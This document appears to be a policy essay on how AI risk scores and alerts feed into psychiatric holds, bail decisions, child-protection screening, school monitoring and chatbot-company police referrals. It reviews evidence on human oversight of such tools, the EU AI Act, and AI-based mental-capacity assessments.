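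The Commission recommends more legal aid money for defence lawyers who face AI evidence, and a specialist centre to train them, research the law and support test cases. These may be its most useful recommendations, because a right to challenge a tool's validity is of little use to a defendant who has no one to read the validation study. A test case could also settle a dispute about a tool for everyone it scores.

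The Commission proposes a joint federal and provincial committee to work out basic safeguards for evidence in criminal cases, so the difficult drafting has yet to begin. Ontario's civil courts are further along. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that a committee had draft rules on AI evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November. The Commission's report covers only criminal justice, so it leaves out hospitals that detain patients, although they raise many of the same problems.

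### A 72-hour emergency hold

A person needs time to use any of these rights. In Ontario, a doctor can have someone held for up to 72 hours for a psychiatric assessment, and the board that reviews involuntary admissions does not review this first hold. California also allows emergency holds of up to 72 hours. Suppose the police bring the woman to an emergency department on a Friday night, and the doctor decides to hold her partly because of a high score. She has no lawyer or expert, and she may be frightened, sedated or psychotic. The hold would end before anyone could examine the tool's validity.

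She may still be able to correct the input data. Before relying on the score, staff could read her the main entries behind it and ask whether anything is wrong or out of date. Suppose a hospital does this for 200 people a year, at ten minutes each, and one file in 20 contains a serious error. This would take about 33 hours of staff time and give ten people a chance to correct a mistake that could lead to their losing their liberty. That seems clearly worthwhile under the test in Mathews v. Eldridge, which weighs the burden of a safeguard against the errors it would prevent.

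Some patients will be too ill to answer, and others will deny things that are true. When the woman disputes an entry, staff would only have to check the original record, not accept her word. If she cannot take part, a relative or an independent advocate could dispute entries for her. A harder problem is that an entry may come from her brother, who could be in danger if she learns what he reported. Staff could then withhold his name or the entry, but someone other than the doctor who wants to hold her should check the entry.

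People have to be able to challenge the tool's validity and threshold before the hospital uses it on anyone. The hospital could publish its local test results, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it. It could also give a patients' organisation the money to hire an expert and the right to bring objections to an independent body. If an objection succeeded, the hospital would have to stop using the tool on emergency holds until it fixed the problem. The woman would then benefit from a challenge someone else had brought months earlier.

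The hospital should save the doctor's own reasons for the hold along with the records needed to recalculate the score. A lawyer could then examine the decision, including how much weight the doctor gave the score. A challenge still matters after the woman has gone home, because the hold stays on her record and could raise her score next time. If a review finds that the hold was based on a wrong entry, the hospital should correct it everywhere the entry has been sent, and mark the hold as mistaken so that future tools do not count it against her.

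## What human review of an AI recommendation achieves

A patient can usually challenge a score only after someone has used it against her. Hospitals and courts also promise an earlier check, in which a doctor or judge reviews the recommendation before making the final decision. This protects a patient only if her doctor can notice that a recommendation is wrong, depart from it, and be right to do so. A recommendation might be wrong because her file contains another patient's assault, or because the brother she threatened has moved abroad. It isn't wrong merely because she hurts no one, since most patients with a 30% risk never do.

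A reviewer can give the machine's output too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias, or she can override good recommendations. Suppose a tool makes the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor overrides 60 of the 100 wrong ones. If she also overrides 5% of the right ones (45), total errors fall from 100 to 85. If she overrides 10% of the right ones (90), errors rise to 130. With this tool, review reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

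### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on review comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first randomized field trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

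The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that requires no payment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
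| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |

Showing judges the tool's recommendation raised their agreement with it by only about six percentage points. Judges who saw the recommendation made the matching decision in about three cases out of four (right-hand column), but judges who had not seen it did so in 70% of cases, so the right-hand column alone overstates the tool's influence.

Showing judges the score also made no measurable difference to their errors. In Imai and colleagues' data, judges gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group. Of these, 211 had a new offence on record in the group without the score and 202 in the group with it, leaving 494 and 503 who had none. Nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but random assignment had made the two groups alike, so each contained about the same share of people who would not have committed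 a new offence. Judges gave signature bonds to about the same number of those people in both groups, so they must also have set needless cash bail for about the same number.

Following the tool in every case would have required cash bail for about 36% of people instead of 25%, and its extra false positives were especially common among non-white defendants. Whether that is worse overall depends on how one weighs needless cash bail against missed offences or court dates. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that for violent crime, the judges' own decisions were better as long as a needless cash bail was at least about a third as bad as a missed offence. For court dates, a needless cash bail had to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date. The tool alone was never clearly better at any ratio they tried.

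Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judges when it decided the same cases. But it is now an old model, and it was given only the facts the PSA uses.

The judges therefore protected people from the tool's harsh recommendations, but mostly by deciding as they would have without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that even the best rule for when to show judges the score, which was to show it only in cases with several high scores, would cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

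*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial, which ran until the end of 2019 with two more years of follow-up. The score changed some decisions. Among people who scored five out of six for risk of new crime, the share given a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But new crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

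Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA may not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail may have little effect on what people do. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, no judge could have improved the results much, however well she assessed the advice. A locked ward physically prevents some harms, so better review could matter more in a hospital than it did in Dane County's courts.

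### When judges override a tool

Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to divert someone. The scores still had some influence on sentencing, since people who barely qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas one would expect their reliance to grow if automation bias were the main problem.

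Judges made many of the overrides deliberately, to be lenient toward young defendants. Being young raises a defendant's score, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. A judge who is lenient because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame has not made a prediction error, so studies that count every such release as a mistake overstate how much an algorithm could improve decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation may have this problem.

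Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues in which a minority of 62 bail judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. All of the judges could see facts that the algorithm lacked, and the difference seems to lie in which facts they used. The better judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Having more information than the tool therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision.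 A hospital could try to teach its doctors which extra facts justify an override, but it would need far more evidence than one small group of judges can provide.

A judge can also use a score without letting it affect the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive conditions before trial. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that many of the 23 judges and officials interviewed in Pennsylvania ignored a sentencing tool and called it "useless" or "a waste of time". An agency that counts how often decisions match the scores can't tell whether a judge weighed the score or cited it after deciding.

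### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

In a laboratory experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to predict misconduct by defendants, with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made participants more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Participants were also poor at judging how accurate their own predictions and the algorithm's were, which makes it hard to know when to override the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite another experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

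Pooled studies of real courts and agencies give somewhat more favourable results. Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. If both rates would otherwise be 30%, incarceration would fall to about 21% and reoffending to about 27%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool may be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways at the same time, so I put more weight on the Wisconsin trial's null result.

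Professionals may also never look at the advice. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had said they were keen to have it, and in tests it predicted sentences better than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, although its predictions were still more accurate than their intuition. Others were used to their existing routine or doubted the software would help.

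Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts should ease fears of automation bias. Automation bias may still be a concern in hospitals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. A radiologist and an AI system look at the same image, so a radiologist who disagrees may reasonably wonder what she has missed. A psychiatrist faced with a score built from 1,800 predictors could have the same doubt, whereas a judge who sees a nine-item points score knows what it leaves out.

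### Child protection in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a period when a software fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

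The workers did not need to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the caller's account and could look up many of the same records, so a score that didn't fit the family would have seemed odd. A doctor who sees only a number can't make that comparison. In the study, an error means a difference between the score shown and the score the tool should have produced, so the results cannot show that the workers were right about which children were in danger.

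Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that workers also reduced the tool's racial disparities. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with nine under the workers' actual decisions. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because some of the children the workers screened out may have needed help. In Virginia, by contrast, human discretion tended to favour white defendants.

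### When an accurate alert misleads

Reviewers may look for errors in a score and miss a more basic problem. In a composite case published in a psychiatric journal, an ambulance brings a confused 45-year-old man to an emergency department. The doctor opens the man's chart, closes alerts warning of a high risk of suicide and violence, and reads that he has a history of psychosis and stimulant use. With other patients waiting and a trauma case on its way, the doctor examines the man briefly and places him on a psychiatric hold. The next day, on a locked ward, the man develops a fever and a nurse finds an infected wound on his thigh. Sepsis had probably caused his confusion.

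Even if both alerts were accurate, they drew the doctor's attention to psychiatry when he should have been looking for an infection, and the screen showed no recommendation for a hold that he could have overridden. The case is only an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens. But in surveys of 68 mental health clinicians in 2018 and 2019, nearly half said they would require a patient to go to an emergency department or inpatient unit because of a suicide-risk flag. Most (87%) thought missing someone at risk was worse than flagging someone who wasn't. Doctors may also fear a lawsuit if they ignore a flag and the patient then attempts suicide.

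### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his view that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". If he is right, the rules don't fix a flawed tool, but they let an agency defend it by saying that a human always decides, and then blame that human when something goes wrong.

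In Allegheny County, workers resisted wrong scores, and in Wisconsin, the tool alone would have been harsher than the judges. Both cases are good reasons to keep a person in the decision, and Green does not propose handing decisions to algorithms. But they don't fully answer his argument that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all and show that people can oversee it in the way the agency claims.

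Kandikatla and Radeljić prefer to match the amount of oversight to the risk and give reviewers proper training and the authority to challenge the output. Both are surely necessary, but authority may not be enough. The Wisconsin judges were free to reject the tool's advice and did so in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, but they made no fewer errors than judges without it. Green seems right about who should carry the burden of proof. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) makes a compatible argument that researchers should test the decisions people make with a tool, not just the accuracy of its predictions. A hospital that has never run such a test shouldn't treat human review as a reason to accept a weaker tool.

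### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of any system it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor its performance, and keep its logs for at least six months. These organisations must generally also tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them, though separate rules apply to law enforcement.

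Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how most of the listed systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The list, in Annex III, includes police risk tools, AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and systems that triage emergency patients or prioritise emergency calls. Systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile individuals, so a vendor can't avoid these duties by calling a listed risk score advisory. Psychiatric detention is not on the list, but a score used in an emergency department might count as triage, and some clinical software is high-risk because it is a medical device. A psychiatric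 ward's discharge score could fall outside both categories.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, which explains the date the Dutch Inspectorate gave for OXREC.

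Green's objection applies to much of this. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reverse a recommendation, but nobody has to show that overseers reverse the right ones. A hospital could probably comply by providing a training course and an override button. The Article 27 assessment is the natural place to ask for more, because the hospital already has to describe its oversight there and could add results from testing it.

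### Designs that might work better

Asking doctors to record an estimate and a decision before they see the score could improve their decisions, and it would let a hospital compare their accuracy with the tool's. In the emergency case, the doctor would have had to examine the man and write down why he might be confused before any alert mentioned suicide. The hospital would also learn how often the score changes decisions, which it can't work out from agreement rates. Withholding the score at first won't suit every alert, since staff may need a warning about violence before they enter a room. A doctor may also cling to her first answer, so the hospital could ask a second clinician to decide whenever she and the tool disagree. That would mean a second opinion in about 30% of cases if doctors disagreed with the tool as often as the Wisconsin judges did, but no one would review the cases where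 the doctor and the tool made the same mistake.

Many agencies ask for written reasons only when someone overrides a tool. Following the tool is therefore easier on a busy night, and a nervous doctor feels more pressure to comply. If the hospital also asks for reasons when she follows the score, she has to name something about the patient that supports detention. She could easily fall back on stock phrases, so a supervisor should check a sample of the reasons against the patients' files.

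The hospital can plant errors to test whether its doctors notice them. It should do this in training sessions with old files, because a false score in a live case could get someone detained. Suppose a doctor reviews 50 files with a planted error, such as an assault from another patient's record, and 50 without one. She objects to 30 of the first group and three of the second, so she is ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the tool is right nine times in ten, her overrides would correct only slightly more errors than they introduce. The same 30 catches would reduce errors far more if she had objected to none of the sound files, so the test needs both kinds of file.

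Tracking what happens after doctors override an AI tool would help them learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people are better at judging their own accuracy and an AI system's when they find out the right answer after each case. In decisions about detention, however, doctors find out only about the patients they release. If a doctor releases 20 patients against the tool's advice and two of them harm someone, the true rate of harm among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the hospital would have to pool results across many doctors and years. It would learn nothing this way about patients detained against the tool's advice, but it could have a second clinician reassess them within a day or two without seeing the first decision.

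## AI alerts that lead to police visits and emergency detention

A second opinion within a day or two helps only people who are already in hospital. Police bring many patients there, sometimes because software flagged something the person typed. Suppose the woman has gone home and writes to a chatbot that her brother deserves to die. The company's classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) marks the message as a threat. A moderator may read the conversation, or the alert may go straight to someone who calls the police. Officers come to her door for a welfare check. If she seems agitated, they may take her to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to hold her.

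Nobody in this chain has all the relevant information. The moderator has read the messages but can't speak to her. The officers who speak to her have probably not read them, and the doctor meets a frightened woman whom the police describe as a danger to her brother. Nobody has to prove anything to a court before the hold begins, so an alert can lead to force within hours, even though it has the least formal power of any AI output.

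### School monitoring

American schools have used such alerts for years. Nearly half of American schoolchildren may be subject to software that can monitor what they type on school devices and accounts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing for one district's records.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Monitoring software called Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says the girl was interrogated and strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

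A 2023 Tennessee law requires any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately, which leaves staff little time to ask what a student meant. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The Danish researchers also intended their score for prevention, but the people who receive alerts are not obliged to use them as the developer intended.

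Alerts also lead to psychiatric detention. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, officers told public school board meetings that they had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities have people examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others. Some alerts may have saved a student's life and others may have led to a frightening examination for nothing, but the totals don't show how many did either. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging.

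Records that the Associated Press obtained from Lawrence, Kansas, give better figures on false alarms. Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Being right about a third of the time is quite good for a tool that looks for rare events if an alert leads to a quiet talk with a counsellor, but terrible if it leads to a police visit.

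District officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member defended it as a trade-off "for the greater good". Students and recent graduates have sued, alleging unconstitutional surveillance.

Alerts can cause harm even when police aren't involved. In Vancouver, Washington, alerts may have outed at least six students to school officials, according to Newsday. Another school board stopped using the software because it might damage students' relationships with adults, the Associated Press reported. If students learn that writing about suicide gets them called to the principal's office, some will stop writing about it, and the school will no longer get the warnings it bought the software for.

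### Chatbot companies and the police

A chatbot company monitors far more people than a school does and knows much less about each of them. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and the company banned it without telling the police. Eight months later, the 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

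O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying that human reviewers had examined the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's account, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. People did review the case, but the company's threshold prevented a referral because it required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

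OpenAI began loosening its referral criteria some months before O'Leary's letter. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, because Van Rootselaar had used a second account.

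The change is understandable, but a target, a means and a date also distinguish a plan from rage, fiction or delusion. A looser rule will catch more people who have plans but don't reveal the details, and more people who have no plans. O'Leary did not state how many other accounts the reviewers had banned for violent content without a referral. Referring them all would have been an easy choice if there were ten, but would have sent police to thousands of harmless people if there were 10,000. It is also unclear whether a referral in June would have prevented a shooting in February. An emergency hold lasts only a few days, though the police might have removed weapons or kept in touch with her.

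OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, more than two a day. The company gave no breakdown of this figure (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and is working on ways to intervene earlier, such as ending chats in which a user fixates on violence.

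OpenAI has a much milder response to self-harm. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that the company may notify this person. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also get alerts about acute distress, without full transcripts.

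An adult who turns on this feature chooses who will check on them and can remove that person at any time. Users do not consent to a police referral in this way. If the police request a user's data, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose it only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

There is less information about other companies. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports that Anthropic referred two conversations to the police within six weeks and has not published a threshold for either. In one, a user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. A company judging a threat against itself has good reason to set a written threshold beforehand.

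Chatbot companies mostly face pressure to intervene more. Canada's government threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes, according to The Logic. In Raine v. OpenAI, the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claims that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company deliberately weakened its safeguards. Lawsuits against intervention mainly target schools, including one by the parents of the girl in Tennessee. Like a hospital that fears releasing the wrong patient, a chatbot company has more reason to worry about failing to report a killer than about sending police to a harmless user. It can expect headlines and a lawsuit if it misses the killer, while the harmless user may never find out who called the police.

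### An alert that leads to a phone call

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers help to patients whom its software flags as being at high risk of suicide. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has scanned health records every month to find the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. A coordinator contacts the veteran's clinician, who reviews the treatment and gets in touch with the veteran. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), VA's head of suicide prevention says the clinician tells the veteran about the elevated risk, offers resources and asks what they could do together.

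The veteran can decline. Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) describes a tool under development that takes the same approach. It would search clinical notes for veterans who have both access to a gun and an opioid use disorder. A clinician would read the notes and might then suggest that the veteran leave the gun with a friend.

The model was not accurate enough to justify anything more forceful. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the original model to records from 2018. The model flagged about 6,300 patients a month, of whom three or four died by suicide within 30 days. About 5% either died by suicide or attempted it. Patients it did not flag accounted for 98% of the suicides.

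The programme still seems to help. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared flagged patients with similar patients from before the programme began, and used patients just below the cut-off to adjust for other changes over time. It estimated a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt. More patients got new safety plans, and psychiatric admissions and emergency visits fell. The fall in admissions is encouraging because clinicians could easily respond to alarming scores by putting more people in hospital.

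There was no measurable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and also found no effect, but they estimated that detecting a 10% difference would require about 1.4 million patients. Neither study randomly assigned patients, so the benefits are uncertain too.

VA has since replaced the model. In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that the original model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to any group of women, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The original model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. Version 2.0 includes both and went into use in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. It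 has 650 predictors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies more of the patients at risk and performs equitably across demographic groups.

REACH VET shows that an organisation can act on a high score without using force. A chatbot company can't copy the programme directly, though. VA already treats these veterans, so their own clinician can call them, and a monthly scan is far too slow for someone who is about to shoot people.

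### Standards when no hearing comes first

Waiting for a judge during a real emergency could be fatal, but the exception for emergencies should be narrow. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group, a federal court held in a case about Palm Beach County's schools that a child's involuntary examination requires a parent's consent except in a "true emergency". Several other safeguards can work without a hearing.

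A named person should read the surrounding conversation before anyone calls the police, and write down why the danger seems real. In Tennessee, that would have meant reading the teasing that came before the joke. If there is time, the reviewer should also speak to someone who knows the person, which is much easier for a school with a counsellor than for a chatbot company. A law that requires staff to report every apparent threat immediately makes the review nearly useless.

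More forceful responses should also require stronger evidence. The table below uses invented burdens and effects for each possible response, and counts a serious harm, such as a suicide attempt, as 100 units. The last column gives the risk above which each response is better than the milder one before it.

| Response | Burden on the person | Share of harms prevented | Worthwhile above a risk of |
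|---|---|---|---|
| Call from a counsellor | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Visit from a clinician | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| Visit from armed police | 5 | 45% | 20% |
| Emergency hold | 15 | 65% | 50% |

Sending the police instead of a clinician adds four units of burden and prevents another 20% of harms. Preventing those harms would be worth 20 units if the harm were otherwise certain, so the risk must exceed a threshold of 4/20, or 20%, to justify sending the police. On these figures, the 5% monthly risk among flagged veterans justifies a phone call but not a visit. If armed officers made some crises worse, so that sending them prevented only 30% of harms in total, the threshold would rise to 80%. The burden should also include the effect on other people, who may stop confiding in anyone once they hear what happened.

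This is an argument for sending someone other than the police when there is no sign of a weapon or an attack in progress. SPLC wants medical providers to decide whether to hold a child, and parents or medical professionals to drive the child to hospital. The Palm Beach County school district reported that Baker Act cases on campus fell by more than 80% after it changed its policies. That suggests many of the earlier detentions were avoidable, but the count can't show whether any students who needed help went without it.

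People should find out afterwards what the software flagged, who reviewed it and what that person told the police. OpenAI warns users before it notifies a trusted contact, but O'Leary's letter contains no promise to tell users about a police referral. A delay makes sense while telling the person could endanger someone or ruin an investigation. But a person who is never told can't correct a mistake, and the resulting hold may raise their risk score at the next hospital.

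Schools and companies should also publish what happens after their alerts. Florida already requires districts to report Baker Act cases on campus. In the first statewide count, 4,844 students had gone from school to an involuntary examination in one year (WUSF, 2022). The data did not identify students, so officials could not tell whether the 233 repeat cases involved a few children or many. A more useful report would give the number of alerts, how many a reviewer dismissed, and how many led to a visit, an arrest or a hold. It would also include the results of those visits, which a chatbot company can learn only if the police report back. And it should count the people whom reviewers decided not to refer and who later hurt someone, because a company that publishes only its referrals can look more careful simply by referring more people.

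## Mental capacity and predictions of what a person would want

Suppose the police have brought the woman to hospital after an alert, and a doctor recommends an antipsychotic drug that she doesn't want. Her risk score may affect whether the hospital can hold her, but the hospital cannot use it to tell whether she is able to decide about the drug. Being unable to decide is a separate ground for overriding her choice, with its own legal test.

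### The test for capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for mental capacity. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any of four things: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. Retaining it only briefly can be enough.

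American law varies by state, but clinicians there commonly assess four similar abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew these from court cases. Appreciation means applying the information to oneself. If the woman can explain what the drug does but is certain that the doctor invented her illness, she understands the information without appreciating it. An English assessor would probably ask whether she can use or weigh the information.

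The test applies to one decision at one time. The woman may be able to decide who visits her but not whether to take a drug with complicated risks. She may also be unable to make a decision on Friday night but able to make it on Monday, after some sleep. A diagnosis doesn't determine whether she has capacity. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which about 40 to 45% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity for treatment decisions, so more than half had it.

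The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also presumes that people have capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that they lack it. If refusing a doctor's advice proved incapacity, only patients who agreed with their doctors would have a right to decide. (Capacity does not always protect psychiatric patients, since England's Mental Health Act lets doctors medicate some detained patients who have it.)

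### AI assessments of capacity

Clinicians often disagree about capacity. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for assessing it and that doctors differ widely in what they count as capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared assessments of 195 patients on a Swiss medical ward. Leaving aside 38 who were unconscious or severely impaired, a senior psychiatrist found 14 patients incapable and 143 capable. Experienced ward clinicians judged eight of the 14 incapable, along with five of the 143. A questionnaire agreed less closely with the psychiatrist, classifying five of the 14 and 12 others as incapable.

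*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. Each model read a summary of the case and the relevant law, then chose one of four legal measures or no guardianship. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the recommendation of a board of three specialists in 86% of cases. The board recommended full guardianship for mental disorder in 66% of cases, so a program that always chose that measure would have matched the board at that rate.

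The models did worst when the board recommended a form of guardianship that the law reserves for people who request it because of old age, disability or serious illness. They matched the board in only about 30% of these 27 cases, and usually chose full guardianship for mental disorder instead. The summaries did not mention whether the person had asked for a guardian, which may explain some of the errors. But Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnosis and too little to the abilities people still had. English law forbids that kind of assumption, which would deprive people of rights the board thought they could keep.

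The models also had no contact with patients and relied on specialists' findings. The example summary already describes a patient's "impaired insight and judgment", so specialists had done much of the assessment before the model was used. Guardianship is also much broader than a decision about one drug, so matching the board on guardianship is weak evidence that a model could assess the woman's refusal.

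Researchers have trained models to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in recordings of people describing a picture. Such signs don't establish that a person lacks mental capacity, because someone with early Alzheimer's may still be able to decide about an operation.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can check a judgment of capacity against what happens later. If a hospital releases a patient who was predicted to be violent, later events can show that the prediction was wrong. But if the hospital respects the woman's refusal and she becomes very ill, she may still have had capacity when she refused, because capable people make decisions that turn out badly. Researchers can therefore only compare a tool's judgments with those of other assessors. Suppose a psychiatrist is right about 85 of 100 patients. A tool that was right about all 100 would agree with her only 85 times, and would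 score worse than a tool that copied her mistakes.

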